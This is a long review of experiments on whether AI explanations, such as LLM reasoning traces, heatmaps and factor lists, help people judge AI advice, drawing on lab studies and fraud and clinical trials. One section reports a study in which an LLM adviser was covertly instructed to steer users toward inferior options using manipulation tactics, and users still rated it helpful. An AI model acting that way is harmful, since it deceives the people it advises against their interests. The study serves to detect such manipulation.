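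Many of these experiments may be missing practice with feedback. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case, which may have protected them from persuasive explanations of wrong answers in the book review task. This kind of learning has had little study. The 2025 meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* includes ten studies that gave participants feedback during the main task, with 98 results from 14 tasks, but only some of those tasks came with explanations. Feedback is much easier to arrange for a fraud analyst, who sees hundreds of cases, than for an applicant who receives one refusal letter and may never learn whether the decision was wrong.

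## Experiments on explanations written by language models

Most earlier experiments used factor lists and highlighted words, which come from fixed procedures that leave little room for rhetoric. A language model told to explain why an answer is correct will usually write a fluent explanation in seconds, even if the answer is wrong, in any tone or format the developer wants. Recent experiments have found that these explanations sometimes set out steps that readers can check and sometimes simply persuade them, depending mainly on the task.

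### Hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared the kinds of explanation that chatbot users commonly see. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The AI, DeepSeek-R1, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

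One group saw only the AI's answer. The other four groups also saw one of these explanations:

- The full reasoning trace, which can run to many paragraphs of calculation and second-guessing.
- A summary of the trace in under 250 words, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.
- A one-sided argument that the answer was correct.
- A two-sided explanation, with one argument that the answer was correct and another that it was wrong.

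A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations, given only the problem and R1's answer. In the table, d′ again measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | – |
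| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so they helped people tell the two apart. One-sided arguments raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. The paper's abstract concludes that both are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The figures for one-sided arguments fit this conclusion only loosely, and the figures for traces do not fit it at all.

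The abstract also states that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw a trace were just as accurate overall as those who saw the two-sided explanation (60.5% and 60.4%), and their d′ was slightly higher.

Palod and colleagues compared each group only with the two-sided group, so they did not test whether traces or one-sided arguments differed from no explanation, although their headline claim depends on that comparison. Of their 12 comparisons of people's judgements, two were significant. The two-sided group was more accurate than the group without explanations (p = .032), and it accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = .017). With 12 comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. A simpler calculation in the paper's appendix puts the two-sided group's gain in accuracy over no explanation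 at 7 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 17.

### What the opposing argument adds

For example, one two-sided explanation was for a problem about the value of an integral, where the AI had correctly chosen π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer went through the calculation. The argument against it listed mistakes a solver could have made, such as a sign error that would have given π²/4 + 2, another of the options. The AI had made none of these mistakes. Readers who can check the sign learn from this that the answer is right, but other readers learn only that mistakes were possible.

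This may be why people accepted fewer right answers when the explanation included the opposing argument. They accepted 74% of right answers with the one-sided argument and 68% with the two-sided explanation, though the difference could be chance. People who said they already knew the solution were right 80% of the time without an explanation and 62% with a two-sided one. That comparison is very uncertain, because few of these people can have known the solution to problems this hard, but a developer whose users are experts should test whether two-sided explanations make them less accurate.

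Two-sided explanations did not make people more accurate in Bansal and colleagues' study. The result here is more encouraging, because the two-sided group did better than people without an explanation on both right and wrong answers. However, Bansal and colleagues' comparison group had already seen the AI's confidence, so the explanations in that study had less to add.

Two-sided explanations suit people such as fraud analysts, who use an AI's advice to make their own decisions. Applicants who are refused a loan are less likely to get them, because a lender has little reason to give arguments against its own decision.

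### Untidy reasoning as a clue

The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for one-sided arguments and least often for reasoning traces. The order should have been the reverse, because the trace was R1's own working, though traces are not always faithful, and the argument came from another model that had never seen it. A developer who chose the type of explanation with the best ratings would have chosen the one with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

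Readers who disliked a trace judged the answer better. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Readers found the trace helpful | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | 113 | 87 |
| AI was right | 62 (55%) | 38 (44%) |
| Readers accepted the answer | 98 (87%) | 31 (36%) |
| Readers judged correctly | 63 (56%) | 58 (67%) |

The AI was right less often when readers found its trace unhelpful. For one-sided arguments there was hardly any such difference (51% and 47%). This may be because traces that lead to wrong answers more often contain visible confusion, which one-sided arguments leave out. If so, developers who tidy up a model's reasoning before showing it to users may be removing a useful warning. The evidence for this is thin, because the numbers are small and people rated each trace after judging the answer. Some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had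 already rejected its conclusion.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations were little help to people solving visual puzzles but helped people answering logic questions a great deal. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing.

The first experiment, with 27 students, also appears in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later version of the paper. There was no sign that explanations helped students recover from the AI's errors. Each explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced a different AI. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when students saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only after the explanation,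 from 3.61 to 3.81. These averages combine paragraphs and heatmaps, so they don't show the effect of the paragraphs alone.

Two further experiments assigned students to groups of 20 and gave each group a different form of help. One used the visual puzzles and the other questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Every student got ten difficult questions, and the AI answered six of them correctly. The table shows how often students chose the correct answer.

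| | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, the AI was right 60% of the time, and students who read its explanations scored higher than that. They also scored 24 points higher than students who saw only its answers. Two-thirds of that gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers (89%, against 63%), and the rest came from replacing more of its wrong answers with the correct option (47.5%, against 27.5%).

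On the visual puzzles, students who saw the model's explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. The paper's first version said that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors" and reported a significant difference between the groups, but the test statistic it gave was identical to the one for accuracy. The later version reports that the difference was just short of significant (p = .055). It drops the paradox from the title and concludes that "no single support strategy was consistently best".

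The later conclusion summarizes the data better. A gap of 21 points between two groups of 20 people is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it does not establish that explanations make people worse at correcting errors. The improvement on the logic questions is more convincing because the differences in accuracy were clearly significant. But the paper again reports the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, so the improvement in error correction may not have been significant.

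Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons for the contrast. Readers can compare a logic question with its explanation line by line because both are text, whereas with a visual puzzle they have to match phrases to shapes. Probabilities were informative on the puzzles, but on the logic questions the model often assigned wrong answers a probability close to 100%. The experiments also used different AIs, whose explanations differed in quality, so the results cannot show which of these reasons matters.

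The students may also have differed from ordinary American test-takers in a way that favoured the model. The researchers recruited them through university mailing lists, paid them in Israeli shekels, and required good English but did not test it. A clear restatement of a dense LSAT passage may have helped some of them understand the question. That would benefit similar users, though perhaps not native speakers.

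### Formats of reasoning

Developers can also choose how to lay out a model's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in every format, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They put one error in some of the solutions. Each participant read six solutions to the same problem, one per format, and looked for errors.

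| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

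Across the six formats in Lim and colleagues' study, a format's popularity had almost no relationship with how well people found the planted errors. The paper concludes that people prefer structured formats but check simple step-by-step reasoning better. This is true of the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, in which people found only 57% of the errors. But the step-by-step format was nearly as popular and did best. The series of smaller problems was equally popular and came second for finding errors, though it also produced the most false alarms.

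The false-alarm rates are based on very few judgements. Each format had about 50, divided between correct and faulty solutions, so 7.7% and 20.8% are probably 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The formats also did not all cover the same questions, because the researchers planted errors in the general-knowledge problems in only two formats. People saw six solutions to one problem, so they could have spotted an error by comparing them, which users of a real product usually cannot do. The large differences in finding errors are worth following up. A developer could start with plain numbered steps, which did well on every measure here, and test any more elaborate layout against them.

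### Persuasive wording

If fluency misleads people, a plainer style might protect them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation of the prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

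The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). Reliance did differ, but only the neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase over showing the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to increase reliance less than neutral ones, possibly because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

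These results suggest that the presence of an explanation matters more than its tone. In an unplanned further analysis, people who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's predictions, and much of the increase came from wrong ones, even though people got feedback after every case. People probably learn less from feedback when the outcome depends partly on luck. A student can fail despite a good argument that they would pass, so readers can't tell from a wrong prediction what was wrong with the explanation.

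Every explanation Marusich and colleagues used supported GPT-4o's actual prediction, so the researchers were not trying to deceive anyone. Models can also write deliberately manipulative explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

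A model can also mislead people by arguing for something other than their interests. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with an AI adviser. Some decisions were purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others were personal, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. People rated the options before and after the conversation.

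One adviser tried to help. The researchers secretly told another to steer people towards a particular inferior option, and gave a third the same aim plus a set of manipulation tactics from psychology. These are the results:

| | Helpful adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to an inferior option | 28% or 36% | 61% or 62% | 60% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
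| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal: switched to an inferior option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Personal: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The table gives two figures where the paper's abstract and results section disagree, and the effect is large by either figure. The tactics did not make the adviser more effective, but more people noticed something wrong when it used them for purchases. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so those percentages include only people who raised the subject themselves. Others may have been suspicious without saying so.

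The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the published version, reports that the hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. (Going from 12.8% to 42.3% multiplies the odds by five.) According to the post, the secret instruction offered the adviser 100 points for the target option, 50 for another inferior one and none for the best.

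The conversations went well beyond explaining an answer. They lasted at least ten turns, and the adviser had a profile of the user's personality. The choices were also hypothetical, so people had nothing to lose by following the advice. But the experiment suggests a realistic way that customer surveys could mislead a company whose assistant recommends its own products. More than three-quarters of users could call the assistant helpful while many of them choose something worse. To detect this, a tester needs decisions with a known best option and a comparison group whose adviser isn't trying to promote particular products.

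### Readers who can check the steps

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. The best result here, on the logic questions, fits that argument, because readers had the passage and the options in front of them and could compare each step of the explanation with them. An explanation can't let readers check a prediction about whether a student will pass a course in this way, and on that task explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy. The visual puzzles were also fully visible, but checking a verbal description of shapes takes more work.

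The science problems support the argument less clearly. Participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged the AI's answer correctly 47% of the time without an explanation and 62% with a trace, as we would expect if they were checking the steps. But those who said they could not solve the problem improved almost as much, from 47% to 59%. They may have been reacting to how the reasoning looked, or following parts of it that they could not have produced themselves.

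Most of these experiments are too small to compare explanations reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' error detection rates, at the usual 5% level of significance, a tester needs about this many judgements of wrong answers in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical error detection rate. If p is 50%, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 390 judgements per group, or roughly 100 people who each see four wrong answers. The number needed is somewhat higher because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group and Cohen and colleagues had 80, so they could reliably detect only differences of 20 points or more. A developer could easily afford a larger test, since Palod and colleagues paid each participant at most $5.

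The developer would need to run the test on the model that will write the explanations. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are much weaker than current models. Current models make fewer mistakes, but Zhu and colleagues' results with simulated readers suggest that they may defend those mistakes better. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations from the same prompts and expected similar results because the texts were similar, but they did not show the new explanations to people.

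## Trials with professionals doing their own work

The volunteers and students in most experiments may have used explanations badly because they did not know the task. A professional who handles similar cases every day is more likely to notice when an AI's reason makes no sense, but may have less to learn from it. Researchers have tested explanations with fraud analysts and clinicians. Most of these trials found that the AI's advice helped, but few of those that measured the explanation's effect separately found a clear additional benefit.

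### Three fraud analysts

Two trials used the same online retailer and the same three professional analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, which took place under more realistic conditions.

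The retailer's model scores every order for its risk of fraud. Software approves the 82% of orders with low scores and rejects the 3% with the highest. Analysts review the rest, which are the orders the model is least certain about.

In the first trial, the analysts judged 200 past orders using only order details such as the addresses, the goods and the card's history. They judged another 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with the score and an explanation from each of three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which works on models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six factors, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

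| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| Score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |
| Score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |

All three explanations seem to recover part of the accuracy that the analysts lost when they were shown the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Pooled across the three methods, the gain is about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 15 by a simple calculation. Even with explanations, the analysts did no better than they had with the order details alone.

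The sample probably explains much of the low accuracy. Half the orders in Jesus and colleagues' sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the orders that analysts normally review. The analysts rejected only 19 to 26% of the orders, which would have been sensible in their normal work. But when half the orders are fraudulent, someone who rejects 22% of all orders can catch at most 44% of the fraud.

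The three methods also based their explanations on quite different factors. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available factors, and the same one appeared in 90% of its explanations. It shared less than a quarter of its factors with TreeInterpreter. The analysts thought LIME did the least to help them work quickly, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods.

### Counting mistakes in money

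Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but a retailer loses much more by sending a $2,000 television to a thief than by turning away a customer who wanted a $20 kettle. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer:

regret = [ (β + δλ) × legitimate orders rejected + α × fraudulent orders approved ] / [ (1 + λ) × all legitimate orders ]

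The orders enter the formula by their value in dollars. The researchers chose the other numbers from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts:

- λ = 3 is what a customer will spend in future, as a multiple of the current order.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a rejection loses the sale, since some customers simply pay another way.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that it loses the customer for good.
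- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraudulent order, as a multiple of its value. It covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper lists it as −3 because it counts revenue, where a loss is negative.)

Rejecting a legitimate order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Suppose the analysts review $1,000 of legitimate orders along with some fraudulent ones. They wrongly reject a legitimate order for $100, which costs $80, and approve a fraudulent one for $50, which costs $150. The legitimate orders are worth 4 × $1,000 = $4,000 to the retailer, including future business. The regret is (80 + 150)/4,000, or 5.75%.

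With these numbers, an analyst who must either approve or reject an order should reject it only if the chance of fraud is above 0.8/3.8, or 21%. An analyst who knew only the 15% fraud rate should therefore approve everything. If fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, approving everything would cost about 13% of possible revenue, and rejecting everything would cost 20%.

Analysts in the second trial could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can in real work. The researchers assumed that the colleague always decides correctly but takes ten minutes, which they added to the decision time. An analyst could reduce regret to zero by escalating every order, so the figures for money and time have to be interpreted together.

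### The second fraud trial

Amarasinghe and colleagues showed the analysts 500 orders in each of seven conditions, with fraud occurring at its true rate. Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed factors picked at random, and the other listed trivia, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4.

| What analysts saw | Money lost (regret) | Seconds per order | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated |
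|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 | 77% | 49% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82% | 49% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 82% | 38% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 81% | 41% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83% | 39% | 2.6% |
| Score and random factors | 9.0% | 56 | 83% | 39% | 1.2% |
| Score and trivia | 9.7% | 62 | 81% | 30% | 1.6% |

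This time the score raised accuracy by about 6 points and saved 28 seconds per order. Most of the time saved came from analysts escalating less often. The score barely changed the money lost, because the analysts used it to approve more legitimate orders and caught no more fraud.

None of the explanations reduced lost revenue. Analysts lost 9.7 to 11.6% of possible revenue with explanations and 8.9% with the score alone, though none of these differences was significant. They also took longer with explanations, 58 to 67 seconds compared with 51, and the increase was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

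Analysts who saw LIME's explanations made the most correct decisions but also lost the most money. They were the most confident too, calling themselves sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when analysts saw only the score. The figures for the other two explanation methods were 27% and 33%. A developer who looked only at analysts' accuracy or confidence would have picked LIME, which had the worst financial result.

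### What the placebos add

If real explanations had improved the analysts' decisions, the placebos would have shown whether the content was responsible. An explanation can also help by making people pause and look again, and random factors might do that just as well. The real explanations didn't improve decisions, but the placebos still help to explain the delay.

Subtracting the ten-minute penalty for escalations shows that analysts themselves spent about 38 seconds on an order with the score alone, 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation and 49 to 53 seconds with a placebo. They seem to have slowed down because they had more to read, regardless of the content.

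Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end of the trial, because they were faster with random factors than with SHAP. But they were faster only because they escalated fewer orders, and each escalation added a penalty to their time. Without the penalty, they took 48 or 49 seconds with both.

The analysts could tell that the placebos were poor. They rated the quality of their information much lower with placebos than with real explanations, and even lower than with the order details alone. They were also less confident with placebos than with real explanations, but their decisions were not measurably worse.

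Clinical researchers have also used placebo explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes faulty explanations for an AI that recommends insulin doses. The researchers made them by shuffling the factors and their contributions, then had experts check that no combination matched a rare but plausible case, since some placebos might otherwise have been good explanations by accident.

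### How much three analysts can show

These three people were the retailer's whole fraud team, so a larger trial would have needed analysts from elsewhere. A bigger problem is that everyone went through the conditions in the same order, with the details first, then the score, then the explanations and finally the placebos. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud in the first two conditions and 30 to 41% in the other five. The explanations may have made them more lenient, but the analysts may also have grown tired or careless as the trial went on. Giving each analyst the conditions in a different order would have helped separate these causes.

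Each condition also contained only about 70 fraudulent orders. The loss with LIME was 30% higher than with the score alone, a difference that would matter a great deal to a retailer, but the trial could not distinguish it from chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues report a statistical power of almost 70% for the effect of explanations on decision time, but give no figure for the effect on money. They recalculated regret with other plausible costs and found no significant difference under any of them. Their choice of parameters therefore probably did not hide a detectable effect, but the sample may still have been too small to reveal a real one.

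The trial gives good evidence that these explanations slow decisions down, but much weaker evidence about whether they change the quality of those decisions. Neither this trial nor the first found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues present their conclusion as drastically different from the first trial's, but I think the difference lies in the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first trial and raised it in the second. The second trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell which was responsible.

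In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they had stopped reading explanations that made no sense and become faster, while another had checked every one. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily verify against the rest of the order, a record of how accurate such reasons had been, and everything on one screen. They also pointed out that in real work they get regular feedback on their mistakes, which neither trial gave them.

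### Clinicians and a biased AI

Medical trials can recruit many more people, but they do not always isolate the effect of the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery. The study compared an AI with explanations to no AI at all, so the anaesthetists' improvement could have come entirely from the AI's predictions.

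*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without an AI, three with an ordinary AI and three with a deliberately biased one. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI.

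The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The ordinary AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs. The heatmap therefore showed the model's bias, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To catch the error, they would have had to realise that the colours showed what the AI had used, and then question why it had used bones to diagnose pneumonia.

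Heatmaps may still help against bias, because the trial's interval includes the possibility that they undo more than half of the damage. But the trial was a favourable test of regulators' hope that clinicians would spot a faulty AI by reviewing its reasons, since the displayed reason was plainly wrong and the readers were medically trained. A heatmap would give no such clue to a subtler bias, such as one that leads a model to base a wrong diagnosis on the correct part of the lung.

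### Trials in which explanations helped

The most encouraging result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The other three groups each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a reason for each, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning.

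Radiologists who saw the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

Part of the 7.2-point gap may also come from more accurate diagnoses, because each format came from a separate request to GPT-4 and the diagnoses differed. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The one extra right answer in 20 cases could account for up to 5 points of the gap if radiologists followed it. The gap was also no longer significant at the usual 5% level after the researchers adjusted for differences in the doctors' experience (p =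 .081).

In one of their cases, the two formats gave different diagnoses. A woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The step-by-step output correctly diagnosed melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list put another kind of cancer first and omitted melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the step-by-step output may have benefited from the reasoning, or simply from a better answer. To separate these effects, a tester has to keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation.

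Another large trial asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees in ten countries to look for bleeding in brain scans. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, and *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published it. Each participant read the same 50 scans in three sessions, once without an AI, once with its prediction and once with its prediction plus annotations on the scan. Gaube and colleagues found that the annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved performance, most of all on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

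Yesil's October 2026 summary, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives some of the published figures. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). That would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%, for example. However, the figure covers only cases in which the advice was correct, and almost any correct advice would help compared with no AI, so it is weak evidence of what the annotations add. The preprint's finding that annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice is more relevant.

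The trial's other main conclusion, that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice, depends partly on how often the AI was right. The AI was correct on 40 of the 50 scans, so a reader who rejected 15% of the correct advice and accepted half of the wrong advice would wrongly reject advice six times and wrongly accept it five times, despite being far worse at handling wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, the order would reverse. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) tested AI advice, but not explanations, with more than 300 medical professionals and also found that ignoring advice was the more common and more harmful failure.

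The annotations fit Fok and Weld's argument about checking. If an annotation marks a suspected bleed, a radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether blood is there. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial showed which areas the AI had based its prediction on, which helps less when the reader cannot tell what it detected in the bones. Checking still takes effort, though. According to Yesil, readers were less than two seconds faster per scan with correct annotated advice than with no AI, and the difference could have been due to chance.

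### Trials that leave out the AI's mistakes

Some of the positive results come from trials in which the AI was never wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave doctors only correct advice. Annotations helped doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays, while the specialists showed no significant improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also used only correct advice, and lists this among its limitations.

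Neither trial can show what the same explanations would do if the AI made mistakes. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation. The AI's advice and explanations both varied in correctness. Explanations in words led participants to over-rely on the AI. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, whose own trial I describe below, cite another study in which explanations of wrong recommendations made clinicians choose worse antidepressant treatments.

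It isn't hard to include AI mistakes in a trial. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging trial in which the investigators changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, on a scale like the one radiologists use for suspected cancer, without telling the people reading the images. A one-category change is too plausible to dismiss at a glance, and it is closer to the errors a good model makes than an absurd answer is.

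### Averages and individuals

In trials that add an explanation after the AI's prediction, most of the improvement tends to come from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its roughly 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the participants in the study it rated most rigorous were not experts.

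*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a much smaller trial, along with large differences between participants. Nine sonographers and one junior doctor in Britain estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images at each of three stages: alone, with the AI's estimate, and with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the AI rated as similar, as a clinician might say this looks like a 30-week fetus they have seen before.

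The clinicians' average error in estimating the fetus's age fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation. The second drop could easily have been due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations always came last. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. The task was unfamiliar to them, because they normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye.

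Individual reactions varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some people's estimates got worse. Confidence rose slightly overall, but participants were less comfortable with using such a system in their own practice at the end of the trial than at the start (3.5 on a five-point scale, down from 4.3).

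These clinicians' opinions of the explanations matched their results, unlike most of the ratings in earlier experiments. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to have improved, and those who did not tended to have got worse (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). With ten people this is only a hint, but it would be useful if it held up, because a hospital could let clinicians who found the explanations unhelpful switch them off. The hospital could not have identified those clinicians beforehand from the factors Nicolson and colleagues examined, since age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

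## Release tests with a pass mark

Before testing an explanation, a developer should decide what result would be good enough to release it. Drug companies in the European Union have had to consult patients about medicine leaflets since 2005. Device makers and British financial firms work under looser rules. AI developers can copy methods from all three fields, although the pass mark for leaflets is less demanding than it looks.

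### Medicine leaflets

EU law requires a medicine's leaflet to reflect consultations with the patients it is for, so that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". It leaves the method open. AKPPM (2025), Kosovo's medicines regulator, hosts a copy of the European Commission's 2009 guideline, which describes one acceptable way to do the test:

1. The company decides what readers most need to know, such as how to take the medicine and which side effects are serious. It writes 12 to 15 questions and the expected answers.
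2. It tries the questions on three to six people.
3. An interviewer gives ten new people a full-colour copy of the leaflet, one at a time, for up to 45 minutes each. The questions use different words from the leaflet and come in a different order. People have to find the information, put it in their own words and describe what they would do.
4. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well enough. Then it tests the same version on ten more.

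The participants should resemble the people who will rely on the leaflet, which for a children's medicine means parents. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part, and the company should try to include people who find written information difficult.

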